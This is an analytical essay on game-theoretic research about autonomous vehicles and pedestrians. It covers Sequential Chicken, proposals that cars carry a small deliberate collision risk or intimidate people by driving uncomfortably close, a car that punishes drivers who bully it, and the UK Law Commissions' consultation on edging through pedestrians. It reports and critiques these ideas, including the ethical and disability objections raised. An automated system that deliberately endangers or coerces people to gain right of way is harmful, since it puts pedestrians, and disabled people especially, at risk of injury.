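- At three squares each, they crash if both go fast, and also if both go slow, because that takes them to two squares each. If one goes fast and the other slow, both get through, three turns after the start. The situation is symmetrical, so in the mixed equilibrium each slows half the time. Half of these encounters end in a crash, and the average score is (−3 − 100)/2 = −51.5.
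- At four squares each, two slow moves lead to the position worth −51.5 and two fast moves lead to a certain crash. If only one player slows, the fast one gets through in two turns and the slow one in three.

The opening turn is therefore this game, with the pedestrian's score first:

| | Vehicle slow | Vehicle fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian slow** | −51.5, −51.5 | −3, −2 |
| **Pedestrian fast** | −2, −3 | −100, −100 |

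Let p be the probability that the vehicle slows. The pedestrian averages −51.5p − 3(1 − p) by slowing and −2p − 100(1 − p) by going fast. The two averages are equal when p = 97/146.5, or about 0.66, and the same holds for the vehicle. When both players slow with this probability, they crash about a third of the time.

That is a high crash rate for two players who both want to avoid crashing, and it comes from starting so close together with no brakes. More distance gives them more chances for one to slow while the other doesn't, which settles the contest. The chance of a crash is about 1 in 8 from six squares and a little under 1 in 200 from sixteen. From sixteen squares, each player slows only about 11% of the time on the first turn, because there is still plenty of time to settle the matter. Soni and Fox describe players as generally seldom yielding when far apart and yielding more readily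 as they approach. But the chance of a crash never falls to zero, however long the approach.

### A small chance of hitting someone

When Fox and colleagues stated this result in 2018, they wrote that if position is the only signal, optimal behaviour must include some chance of allowing a collision. Camara and Fox put it more bluntly in a later workshop paper, *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation*, writing that to avoid freezing, the vehicle must be "programmed to deliberately collide with the pedestrian with a small but non-zero probability".

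The probability that the vehicle won't stop could be very small. Soni and Fox suggest that people would consider a real collision as bad as losing something like millions of seconds. If a pedestrian considers a crash as bad as losing a million seconds and waiting takes 5, a 5-in-a-million chance of being hit is enough to make waiting the better choice. But suppose a fleet has a million contested encounters a day and pedestrians push on in 1% of them. The fleet would then hit about 18 people a year, each because its software had carried out its threat not to stop.

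This result is partly due to the game's design. Its players cannot stop, because a game in which both could wait forever might never end. A real car could avoid nearly all the crashes in the four-square game by braking at the last moment. But that wouldn't solve the car's bargaining problem, because its threat not to stop would then be a bluff.

The choice of equilibrium also matters. The four-square game has two other equilibria, in which one side always slows and the other always goes fast, and nobody crashes in either. Fox and colleagues wanted a rule that would lead two strangers with no shared history to the same equilibrium, and their rule discards these two where it can. Real strangers can often rely on a zebra crossing or a local custom about who goes first. A custom that vehicles always yield is one of the discarded equilibria. It is safe, and the vehicle gets stuck only if people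 never stop coming.

The opposite custom, that pedestrians always yield, also prevents crashes as long as everyone follows it, but it is stable only because a pedestrian who broke it would be in danger. The central claim therefore holds in a narrower form, that a vehicle cannot *make* people give way if it can only yield or drive on and nobody has reason to fear it. People may still let it through out of politeness or because of a rule, but the model includes neither.

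### Discomfort in place of collisions

Camara and Fox call deliberate crashes an undesirable and unethical solution. Their alternative relies on the equations requiring only some penalty for pedestrians who push in, not necessarily a collision. A mild penalty that happens often can deter as well as a terrible one that happens rarely. For someone who would lose 2 seconds by waiting, a guaranteed unpleasantness as bad as losing 3 seconds is a stronger deterrent than a one-in-a-million chance of a crash as bad as losing a million seconds.

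They mention several candidates, including sounding the horn, showing offenders on a video billboard and spraying them with water. They note reports that one Chinese province sprayed jaywalkers and that the city of Shenzhen displayed images of them. They chose to develop the option of driving uncomfortably close. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into an intimate zone (up to 0.45 metres), a personal zone (to 1.2), a social zone (to 3.6) and a public zone beyond that. People dislike it when a stranger comes too near, and a vehicle could use this dislike without touching anyone.

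Camara and Fox (2021), in *Space Invaders*, connected these zones with a more exact idea, the physical trust requirement. It holds whenever what happens to one party depends on the other's next decision. For a pedestrian in the path of a vehicle, two distances mark it out:

- The vehicle cannot stop in time if it is closer than vt + v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, t its reaction time, μ the grip of its tyres and g gravity.
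- The pedestrian can get clear without help if the vehicle is further away than vs + wv/u, where s is the pedestrian's reaction time, w the vehicle's width and u the pedestrian's walking speed.

At some distances, the vehicle can still prevent a collision but the pedestrian cannot. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 30 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and a coefficient of friction of 0.7. The pedestrian takes one second to react and walks at 1.1 metres per second. The car needs about 9 metres to stop, and the pedestrian can get clear only if it is at least 22 metres away. Between 9 and 22 metres, the pedestrian depends on the car to brake. When Camara and Fox set the vehicle's speed to walking pace, this trust zone matched Hall's social zone to within 4%. They suggest that the social zone may exist because it is where people have to rely on each other.

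The match is suggestive, but it also makes the remedy look less mild. A vehicle at walking pace enters someone's trust zone by rolling up to within a couple of metres, but at road speed it has to drive at a person who can no longer get out of the way. Nobody gets hurt if the brakes and sensors work, but the pedestrian bears the risk that they don't. The discomfort may also wear off. If people dislike a close approach because it might end in a collision, they may stop minding once they have seen the vehicle stop many times, and then the penalty would fade. Discomfort that comes from the closeness itself might last longer, though a person in a hurry can decide to put up with it.

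Camara and Fox have doubts themselves. They note that engineers have a professional duty to make systems safe for the public, and that there is almost no precedent for building one that harms people on purpose, even if others benefit. A death caused by a deliberate programming decision might count as premeditated. They consider the legal status of even small penalties unclear, and the closest comparison they offer is the 2014 controversy over a Facebook experiment that showed some users sad news without their consent. They also worry about vehicles that would judge people by age, gender or clothing to predict who will give way. British law reformers cited the model in their review of automated vehicles.

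### From a board game to a real vehicle

Researchers have tested the model in a series of increasingly realistic experiments. In the first, people played Sequential Chicken as a board game. Camara and Fox report that the average player's choices were consistent with a preference for saving time over avoiding crashes. This is unsurprising, since a crash in the game only meant that two pieces landed on the same square.

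Next, in *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, Camara, Cosar and colleagues had people play the game on foot. They recruited 18 staff and students from Lincoln's computer science department and put them in pairs on a plus-shaped track of 40-centimetre squares. Both players started ten squares from the middle. About every two seconds, each secretly picked a card marked 1 or 2, then they showed their cards at the same time and moved that many squares. The model fit their moves best when it treated a crash as being as bad as losing two thirds of a turn, or a little over a second. Players departed from the model's optimal strategy in 11% of their moves, which the researchers considered a good fit.

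The researchers rightly did not take the crash cost at face value. The players knew they were safe in a laboratory, some of them probably treated the game as a race, and bumping into a fellow volunteer does little harm. In *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles*, Camara, Cosar and colleagues (2020) then let nine pairs walk naturally from six metres away, which yielded 14 games with usable tracking data. The workshop paper describes the results as similar.

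In 2021, Camara and colleagues used virtual reality to give pedestrians a vehicle to fear. In three experiments, with 11, 9 and 6 participants (some took part more than once), people wearing headsets crossed a road as a car using the model approached. In the first two, the car drove at 30 km/h and never slowed below 15 km/h. Participants crossed ahead of it in only 6 of 55 encounters in the first experiment and 12 of 130 in the second. In the third, a smaller vehicle on a park path could slow to 4 km/h, and participants crossed first in 30 of 88 encounters. The researchers attributed the difference to the lower speed rather than the vehicle's appearance.

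The fitted penalty for a crash was 330 and the fitted value of time was zero. Camara and colleagues read this as people caring 330 times as much about a crash as about saving one turn. But there is no finite ratio when time is worth nothing, and they concede that they could hardly distinguish 330 from infinity with their data. The safer conclusion is only that people wanted very much not to be hit. The model also fitted less well than it had in the laboratory, with 32% of actions in the second experiment and 21% in the third departing from the optimal strategy. In the first experiment, people slowed down soon after they saw the car, much earlier than was optimal under the model.

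No participant had been told that the car was automated, and they behaved like careful people in front of an ordinary car. The freezing robot problem, however, concerns people who have learned that the car will stop.

The first trial with a real vehicle came in April 2026. Soni and Fox used OpenPodcar2, an open-source vehicle that carries one passenger. Every half second, its software compared when the vehicle and the pedestrian would reach the point where their paths crossed. If neither would clear that point before the other arrived, the software used the model to choose between keeping the vehicle's speed and halving it, treating a crash as equivalent to a 100-second delay. The researchers had to hide pedestrians from the vehicle's usual obstacle avoidance, which would otherwise have steered around them. A passenger held down a switch and could stop the vehicle at once by letting go.

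Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings. They read in printed instructions that the vehicle would change its speed either to let them pass or to try to pass in front, "like a human driver". Because the vehicle could travel at only 0.2 metres per second, participants had to take small steps, one per floor tile, which slowed them to a similar degree. They had a mild reason to hurry because the session ended when they finished their crossings.

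Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 were contested, meaning that the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide. (One crossing could supply several.) The pedestrian ended up going first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. This near-even split is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer whenever the pedestrian won and further back whenever the pedestrian lost. The experimenter did this to produce more contested moments, but it would also have pulled the results towards an even split whatever the vehicle's strategy.

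At 4 metres from the crossing point, almost nobody had slowed to yield. By the time people reached it, almost everybody had, unless the vehicle yielded first. With a crash cost of 3 seconds, the model closely reproduced this S-shaped curve of yielding against distance.

Nobody would walk into an ordinary car to save 3 seconds, but a collision with this vehicle at 0.2 metres per second would hardly have hurt, and everyone knew that a person on board would intervene. An aborted crossing counted as a failure, with the participant declared "dead", but that is a weak substitute for being run over. The fitted number also combines the penalties for a collision and a near miss, because the model applies the same penalty whenever both parties are in the squares around the crossing point, whether they touch or only come uncomfortably close. If people were mostly avoiding an awkward near miss, 3 seconds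 may be about right.

### Who yields when one side has more to lose

These experiments all fitted a version of the model in which a crash is equally bad for both sides. On a street the pedestrian has much more to lose, and sources disagree about how this affects yielding. Camara and Fox's 2022 review states that the weaker party yields more, whereas Soni and Fox state that the pedestrian's chance of yielding stays the same while the car becomes less likely to yield.

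The mixed equilibrium supports neither, since how often each side yields depends only on the other side's crash cost. If the pedestrian's crash cost in the four-square game stays at 100 but the vehicle's drops to 10, the vehicle still slows 66% of the time on the opening turn, while the pedestrian now slows only 61% of the time, so the pedestrian yields less often despite having more to lose. Soni and Fox are right that raising the pedestrian's crash cost changes only the vehicle's behaviour, but in this equilibrium the vehicle would yield more often.

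The 2022 claim makes more sense given the rule the 2018 paper uses to choose an equilibrium. As Camara, Cosar and colleagues explain it, the rule starts from an equal mixture of the equilibria, leaving out asymmetric ones where possible. Each side then responds repeatedly to the average of the other's past behaviour until their behaviour settles. This leads to the mixed equilibrium when crash costs are equal. If the costs are unequal, none of the equilibria is symmetric, so presumably all of them stay in the starting mixture.

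In one-shot chicken with the earlier crash losses of 100 for the pedestrian and 10 for the car, the rule has both sides yield at first, because in the starting mixture each side goes ahead about a third of the time, which is too risky for the other. As the yields accumulate, each side looks less likely to go. The car, which can tolerate a 1 in 10 chance that the other side goes, starts going ahead before the pedestrian, who can tolerate only 1 in 100. From then on the pedestrian always yields. Risk dominance picks the same outcome.

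Camara and Fox conclude from their version that buying a heavy SUV can be rational for drivers in a hurry, because others will get out of its way, but that the advantage disappears once everyone else buys one too. They suggest taxes or other penalties to discourage such purchases. Their conclusion is plausible, but it depends on people settling into the one-sided equilibrium, and experiments that assume a crash is equally bad for both sides cannot show whether they do.

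### Does the threat do any work?

Soni and Fox conclude that the model can explain how pedestrians behave around a real vehicle in controlled conditions. Their yielding curve is good evidence that people slow down more as a conflict gets closer, but many simpler accounts predict the same thing. A person who follows the rule "slow down when it looks close", with some variation in what counts as close, would also produce an S-shaped curve. They did not compare the model with any of these simpler accounts, though the data are open for others to do so.

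The model also fits worst in the last metre, where a threat should matter most. It predicts that pedestrians there will yield about half the time, because each side has to stay unpredictable, but almost all the real pedestrians yielded. Soni and Fox consider the discrepancy unimportant in practice, because people seldom got that far without yielding, and they suggest that the way the model divides up space may explain some of it. But the pedestrians seem to have acted more like people who intend to stop if they have to than like people playing a mixed strategy.

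The fitted number is odd for another reason. In the mixed equilibrium, a pedestrian's rate of yielding reflects the vehicle's penalty for a crash, which the software set at 100 seconds. If participants had been playing the equilibrium against that vehicle, the fit to their behaviour should have given 100 rather than 3. Soni and Fox acknowledge the mismatch and propose to model each side's uncertainty about the other. Participants couldn't have known the vehicle's penalty, which makes it harder to maintain that their yielding was a response to its strategy.

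Most importantly, the trial lacked a comparison vehicle that posed no threat of collision. A direct test would have people cross many times in front of two vehicles that look and move alike, except that one always stops in the end. It would measure whether people learn to push in front of that vehicle and how much they delay it. If it still got through most of the time, the other vehicle's small risk of collision would bring no benefit.

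The passenger had to make three emergency stops during the trial. The participants involved all said they had been deliberately testing whether the passenger would react, and would not have been so aggressive without that safeguard. This hints at the behaviour Millard-Ball predicted from people who are sure they are safe. But the instructions had told every participant that the passenger would step in if they were at risk, and only three of the 540 crossings ended in an emergency stop.

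## People who take advantage of cautious machines

The best argument for building assertive machines is that people take advantage of cautious ones. If drivers push in front of any car they know will stop, a car that sometimes refuses to yield is only defending its place. This argument depends partly on how people behave, which researchers have tested in several ways.

Many people say they would take advantage of cautious automated cars. In a study by the London School of Economics and the tyre maker Goodyear, reported by GeekWire, a British participant predicted that the cars would always stop, "so you're going to mug them right off". Liu, Du and colleagues surveyed 998 drivers in China and South Korea with an eleven-item questionnaire for *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (2020). In both countries, drivers expressed a greater intention to bully automated vehicles than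 to bully other human drivers. Men and younger drivers reported a greater intention to drive aggressively than women and older drivers did. Onlookers also tend to find aggressive driving more acceptable, and less immoral, when the victim is an automated car.

But people risk nothing by sounding tough in a questionnaire. Their choices are more informative when they have something to gain or lose.

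### Less consideration for machines

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments in which people played games for money against either an anonymous person or an AI agent. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and each played one game once. In the main experiments, the AI agent cooperated as often as people had in the same game, so any difference in how participants treated it came from knowing that it was a machine.

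One of the games was chicken, with these payoffs in points worth 2 cents each (the participant's come first):

| | Other player yields | Other player goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant yields** | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| **Participant goes ahead** | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

In the first chicken experiment, which had 204 participants, 69% yielded to a person and 56% yielded to an AI agent. Their predictions for the two were almost the same, with 67% expecting the person to yield and 70% expecting the AI agent to. Participants' lower rate of yielding to the AI agent therefore wasn't due to a belief that it was more likely to give way, or to distrust of it.

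Going ahead was the more profitable choice against either opponent. It earns more on average than yielding whenever the other side yields more than 40% of the time, and both kinds of opponent yielded about 69% of the time. A player who went ahead could expect 69 points, compared with 55 for one who yielded. Most people gave up the extra 29 cents when taking it would have been at another person's expense, and a smaller majority did so when it would have been at a machine's. On this evidence, people show machines less courtesy than they show each other, but still a good deal of it.

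The chicken result is also weaker than some of the others. Its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.05. When Karpus and colleagues had 214 more people play chicken against AI agents described differently, more of them yielded than before. The researchers attribute this partly to people exploiting the agents less and partly to people being more risk-averse during the COVID-19 pandemic.

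The gap was much wider when people knew that the other side had already cooperated. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and taking 100 while leaving the first player nothing. Among second players who were trusted with this choice, 75% shared with a person but only 34% shared with an AI agent. The researchers also designed a game in which one player takes a risk purely out of kindness, with no chance of earning more. In response, 43% of participants reciprocated when that player was a person and 22% when it was a machine. Those who exploited the machine felt significantly less guilty than those who exploited a person.

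People seem to have exploited the machines mainly for the money, rather than for the pleasure of beating them. Karpus and colleagues tested this with the Stag Hunt, a game in which a player who defects against a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than they would have earned by cooperating. Participants cooperated with people 86% of the time and with AI agents 80% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

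It is hard to call this behaviour wrong when nobody loses by it. In one version of the replications, participants learned that the AI agent earned money for an institution, and they still exploited it in the Trust game. But an institution losing money is different from a passenger being late for work. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for experiments in which the machine's payoff clearly matters to somebody. Until somebody runs them, the findings apply better to an empty robotaxi than to one carrying passengers.

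People don't treat machines this way everywhere. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 of the earlier American participants. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

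| | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust, second player, United States** | 75% | 34% |
| **Trust, second player, Japan** | 66% | 56% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, United States** | 49% | 36% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan** | 41% | 42% |

The percentages show how many participants cooperated. Neither of the Japanese differences was statistically significant, although the one in the Trust game could still reflect a modest effect. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7. The researchers had expected some exploitation of machines in Japan too. They did not repeat the chicken game, so the results don't show whether Japanese drivers would make room for robotaxis. Still, a manufacturer that makes its cars more assertive because "people" exploit polite machines may be relying on a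 habit that varies between countries.

In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), Karpus asks whether a self-driving car that nobody lets in from a side road should be "less polite and more aggressive in order to be useful". The 2021 paper does not recommend this, but suggests that machines might be treated better if they passed as human. It also warns that people might then start to exploit real humans they suspected of being machines. Volvo similarly announced in 2016 that it would leave its first automated cars unmarked so that other drivers would not pick on them.

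### Punishing a driver who pushes in

A machine can also treat people differently according to how they have treated it. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested a simulated car that gives way to a bully and then punishes them at their next meeting.

A Stackelberg punishment takes the leader-follower calculation of the 2016 Berkeley planner, with the car's reward R and the driver's best response b(u), and adds a cap θ on the driver's reward H:

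- Choose the u that maximizes R(u, b(u)), subject to H(u, b(u)) ≤ θ.

The car therefore tries to keep the driver's result at or below θ while giving up as little of its own as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the game, tracking the best result the car can get for each possible result for the driver. It then picks the car's best result among those that keep the driver within the limit.

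The game takes place on a one-lane bridge, with the car at one end and a human driver at the other. Whoever starts closer has the right of way. The driver earns 13 cents for crossing, minus 1 cent for every two seconds it takes. In a simplified version of this game, the cap produces three kinds of behaviour:

- With a cap of 12 cents or more, the car lets the driver cross first.
- With a cap from 10 up to 12 cents, the car always crosses first and as fast as it can, even when the driver has the right of way.
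- With a cap below 10 cents, the car goes first and dawdles on the bridge.

Without a cap, the calculation used to punish bullies would have the car take the bridge every time, making it a bully too. Cooper and colleagues avoided this by programming the car to follow the right-of-way rules except in the round after a driver bullied it, when it switched to the calculated policy. They set the cap at 2 cents, which made the car block the bridge for 18 seconds. The car also honked when a driver bullied it and throughout the punishment round.

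Each participant played 20 rounds. The control group of 18 faced a car that always backed off when challenged, and the experimental group of 37 faced the car that punished bullying. In the control group, 16 participants bullied the car, and all of them did so again. One explained that since the other car was "completely submissive" they did whatever suited them. In the experimental group, 31 participants bullied the car, and 14 of them never repeated it (p = 0.0016 for the difference between the groups). One wrote that one punishment was enough for them to see that the gain from barging through "was quickly lost in the next round".

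This supports both halves of the case for firmness, at least in a game. People repeatedly exploited the submissive car, and many stopped when the car punished them for it. The control participants also knew they were taking advantage, since only 32% called their own driving fair, compared with 73% in the experimental group. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of the delay from that of the horn, and more than half of the bullies who met the punishing car tried again.

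### Why a punished bully differs from a pressured bystander

The punishing car and a car that cuts in ahead of a careful driver make different people wait. The punishing car delays only drivers who take its turn. Drivers who keep to the rule, including timid ones, cross the bridge as quickly as if the penalty did not exist. A car that cuts in gains most from the people who are most willing to brake, and they can't avoid the delay by behaving well.

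Pressuring and punishing also create different incentives. A car that pressures careful drivers gains each time it succeeds, so it has a reason to do it as often as possible. A car that punishes drivers loses time, because it has to sit on the bridge too, and it gains only if drivers behave better later. If its policy worked perfectly, it would never have to punish anyone. An extortion strategy, by contrast, takes the larger share even when its partner cooperates.

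Punishment can still be unfair. In the simplified game, a driver gains about 2 cents by pushing in and loses at least 8 to the penalty. A penalty larger than the gain makes sense if the car might miss some offences, but this car missed none. The car also has to judge correctly who was at fault. The starting positions settled that at the bridge, but at a crowded merge two reasonable drivers may each think it is their turn.

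On a road, the car would also need to meet the same driver again and recognise them. A driver who barges past a robotaxi will probably never meet that car again, though a fleet could recognise number plates and share them among its cars. That would make the threat more effective, but a private company would then be keeping a list of drivers to obstruct. Blocking a real bridge for 18 seconds would also delay the innocent drivers behind the offender.

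### When a whole population adapts

The control group learned to exploit the submissive car within a few rounds. In *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023) model what would happen if everybody on the road did the same. They argue that designing a machine to stay safe whatever people do can increase the danger, because people change their behaviour in response.

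The model has a large population of people and another of machines, which meet in pairs and play a version of chicken. Over many meetings, people shift toward whichever choice has been earning them more. The model assumes that they ignore the small chance of an accident, because most people never experience one and so have little idea how likely it is, but the machines' designers can see the accident rate across the whole fleet.

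"Worst-case safe control" means the machines always yield, so in the model more and more people go ahead until everyone does. Every meeting is then between a pushy person and a yielding machine. If such meetings are more dangerous than ones where both hold back, the accident rate rises even though the machines are as careful as before.

The paper illustrates this with a simulated narrow road that has gravel beside it. When a person refuses to slow down, a machine that insists on a safe distance has to drive onto the gravel, where it may crash. The paper gives rewards and accident probabilities for each combination of choices. For one type of meeting, in which aggression lowers the total reward and raises the risk, they imply the following results:

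| | People who yield | Accidents per 100,000 meetings | Average reward, person | Average reward, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Machines always yield, at the start** | 90% | 81 | 69 | 61 |
| **Machines always yield, after people adapt** | 0% | 109 | 97 | 18 |
| **Both sides play the mixed equilibrium** | 74% | 95 | 53 | 53 |
| **Proposed policy** | 100% | 86 | 53 | 74 |

Zhang and colleagues propose that machines yield about 74% of the time and otherwise go ahead, just often enough to make yielding worthwhile for people. As long as too few people yield, the machines go ahead more often. Once people have adapted, there are about a fifth fewer accidents than with machines that always yield, and the total reward is higher.

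But the last two columns show that people's average reward falls from 97 to 53, while the machines' rises from 18 to 74. The proposed policy is safer because it trains every person to give way to machines that sometimes don't. Someone could argue that fewer crashes justify this, especially since people got the 97 by pushing in. But people also end up with less than the 69 they had at the start, when nine in ten of them were yielding.

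The argument also depends on the type of encounter. Zhang and colleagues describe four types, and in two of them, machines that always yield are less safe than they could be. In the other two, it is safest for exactly one side to go ahead, because two hesitant drivers take longer to decide who goes first or slow down dangerously in fast traffic. In these cases, a machine that everyone knows will yield gives the safest result available, even after people have learned to exploit it.

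This study had no human participants, and its assumption that everyone eventually pushes ahead is too strong. Some people who played the bridge game never bullied the car in 20 rounds, although they would have gained by doing so. The model is best read as showing that a safety engineer cannot assume people will stay as considerate as they were when the machine arrived.

### When nobody has to fear a crash

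Hirokazu Shirado, who worked on that model, has also tested what happens when a machine removes the danger from a game of chicken between real people. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people drive small robot cars over the internet. Two cars faced each other on a single-lane road. A driver could swerve off the road to let the other pass, but this cut the car's speed by 75%. Drivers earned up to $1.50 per round, less if they arrived later and nothing if they took more than 30 seconds. The same two people played ten rounds, so they could both do well by taking turns to swerve.

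Some cars had autobraking, which stopped the car once when it came close to an obstacle. Others had autosteering, which swerved the car off the road at the last moment if the driver had not, and some had both. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send each other two set messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which drivers were taking turns.

| | Without messages | With messages |
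|---|---|---|
| **Manual driving** | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| **Autobraking** | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| **Autosteering** | 0% | 0% |
| **Both systems** | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds with manual driving, 48.6% with autobraking and only 4.7% with autosteering. Shirado and colleagues attribute the drop with autosteering to a change in payoffs. Normally, a driver who refuses to swerve risks earning nothing. With autosteering, the worst outcome for that driver is a late swerve, which earns no less than an early one. Refusing to yield is then never the worse choice, so most people drove straight at each other and relied on the software to swerve.

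A car that always gives way changes the incentives of the person opposite it in much the same way, which supports the worry about gentle machines. But autobraking was also a safety system, and people who had it yielded more. It gave them time to see what the other driver wanted but left them to work out who should go first. Making a machine safer therefore doesn't have to make the people around it less considerate. It depends on whether the safety feature also lets them refuse to yield without consequence.

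The researchers also scored how much each driver's path benefited the driver and how much it benefited the other person. Purely self-interested driving rose from 13.6% of the time with manual control to 79.3% with autosteering. Pushing on did little harm when both cars would swerve anyway, so this is less of a moral decline than it sounds. Drivers with autosteering crashed less, and among pairs who could send messages they earned about 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for manual drivers. The group with both systems is more troubling, because those drivers rarely took turns even though doing so would have earned them the most.

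The habit may also persist after the technology is switched off. In another 15 pairs, Shirado and colleagues turned off autosteering after five rounds, and the drivers did not give way significantly more often in the remaining five. With so few pairs and rounds, this is only weak evidence that drivers used to being protected take a while to become considerate again.

Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, then asked whether people behave better when they know that the cars are real. They put 240 people into 120 pairs. Half of the pairs drove palm-sized robot cars and half drove virtual copies on the same kind of road, with nearly identical views and controls. In the sessions without autosteering, the results were:

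| | Virtual cars | Real cars |
|---|---|---|
| **Crashes, without messages** | 18.7% | 11.3% |
| **Crashes, with messages** | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| **Turn-taking, without messages** | 15.3% | 4.7% |
| **Turn-taking, with messages** | 17.3% | 24.7% |

People crashed less when the cars were real, although a crash cost them the same money. Using real cars increased turn-taking when the drivers could send messages and reduced it when they could not. The researchers suggest that drivers of real cars swerved later, leaving the other driver less time to notice the concession and use it, and that messages made up for this. A self-driving car may therefore need to show clearly that it is giving way if people are to give way in return.

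With autosteering, nobody took turns in any condition. Purely self-interested driving rose from 19.4% to 66.6% of the time. One driver with autosteering wrote, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver or how they performed." Drivers of real cars without autosteering were more likely to write about what "we" did.

### From cents to streets

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. In the chicken game that Karpus and colleagues used, a crash cost a player only 40 cents more than yielding to an opponent who went ahead. Researchers can't raise the stakes much because the vehicle must by law never hit anyone, as Soni and Fox note of their own trial. People on a street have far more reason to hold back, and the drop in crashes with physical toy cars suggests that people become more careful when the setting seems less like a game. But they may become less careful once they are sure that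 a car will stop.

Participants in the Karpus experiments played only once, so they had no chance to learn how the machine behaves. The results may therefore understate how much commuters would take advantage of a self-driving fleet after a year of driving beside it. They may also overstate it, because anonymous online players don't have to worry about neighbours, police, cameras or embarrassment in front of passengers.

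Evidence from roads also supports the experiments' findings, though less clearly. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), which uses recordings from Waymo's robotaxis, reviews the earlier field studies. In a field experiment separate from the pedestrian trial, Soni and others found that drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an automated vehicle, which they attributed to its defensive driving. Wen and others found in Waymo's data that people also leave less time between themselves and an automated car ahead, and Rahmati and others found the same with an instrumented test vehicle.

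Accepting a smaller gap is fairly good evidence of exploitation, because the driver relies on the automated car to make room. Following closely is weaker evidence. It takes no time or space from the car in front, and people may do it because they find that car's movements easy to predict.

Riders interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) also described robotaxis as overly cautious and prone to being cut off. One said that drivers in Wuhan don't necessarily yield, so the robotaxi "ends up braking hard all the time" when they change lanes or overtake. A few riders' impressions can't show how common this is, or whether those drivers would treat a cautious human any better. But they do show that the cut-ins make the ride worse for real passengers, an effect the experiments with AI agents left out.

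None of this shows that a firmer car would do better on a real road. Testing that would mean running a gentle and a firm version of the same car in the same city for months and counting both the cut-ins and the crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives a reason to count the crashes carefully. In its tests of the driving software Autoware.Universe, the automated car had the right of way on a roundabout but crashed several times when it did not respond to aggressive vehicles from lower-priority lanes until they were already in its path.

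## The British question whether a vehicle may edge through pedestrians

In November 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that advise on law reform, asked the public whether it would ever be acceptable to program a highly automated vehicle to "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who does not move "faces some chance of being injured". Fox and colleagues had already modelled this kind of threat.

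The government had asked the Commissions to prepare British driving law for self-driving vehicles. Human drivers bend many road rules in the name of common sense, and programmers need to know how far software may do the same. As test cases, the Commissions asked whether a self-driving vehicle may mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through pedestrians, and said they had no preconceived ideas about any of the three.

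### Why the Law Commissions asked

The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart gave practical reasons for the question in their joint consultation paper. Pedestrians had run in front of trial vehicles, and people who fail to give way can make it hard for a vehicle to leave a car park. Some prospective passengers feared that a group might surround their vehicle and trap it. The Commissions also quoted the Sequential Chicken study's conclusion that a vehicle needs a credible threat of collision to make progress.

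The Commissions then considered what human drivers do. On a busy shopping street, a driver with the right of way may edge forward, and people move because the car might touch them. The Commissions thought this might be acceptable in some places but clearly not in others. For example, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic forbids drivers to cut through processions or files of schoolchildren with an adult in charge.

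Their main example was people gathered around a casualty in the road. A human driver would see why nobody was moving, but an automated system might detect only that people were in the way. A shorter version of the paper, the Law Commissions' *Automated Vehicles*, describes a car that edges forward without detecting the casualty in its path while bystanders shout at it to stop. The Commissions used this example to ask whether a person on board who notices the danger should have a duty to step in.

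The example also shows where the game of chicken is a poor model of a crowd. In chicken, both sides want to go first, but people protecting a casualty want to stay where they are and may accept a good deal of risk to do so. If the threat does work, the result is worse, because the helpers step back and leave the injured person in front of the wheels.

### About 60 against and 30 in favour

The Law Commissions received 178 responses to their paper. According to their analysis, *Automated Vehicles* (2019), 125 respondents addressed the question about edging through pedestrians. Around 60 were strongly against it, and around 30 argued for it, mostly with limits or safeguards.

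These people and organisations chose to write in, so they are not a representative sample of the public. The question also included a chance of injury, so someone who would accept a car that creeps forward and always stops before touching anyone could reasonably have answered no.

Many opponents found the idea shocking. One, David Hunter, compared it to asking whether automated vehicles should be able to hit pedestrians. The most specific objection was about disabled people. A blind person may not know which way the car is going, a deaf person may not hear it, and a wheelchair user may not be able to move away in time. The charity DeafblindUK would accept edging only if the sensors could stop the vehicle before any contact.

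Others objected that edging puts vehicles above people. John Parkin, a professor, wrote in his response that it implies vehicles have rights equal to or greater than those of humans. Sustrans, a charity that promotes walking and cycling, wanted automated vehicles to stop for people in the carriageway "in all circumstances". The argument that edging puts vehicles above people is persuasive when the car is empty, but weaker for a full bus, because stopping makes the passengers wait. The objection about disabled people holds in both cases, since saving passengers a few minutes cannot justify injuring someone who could not get out of the way.

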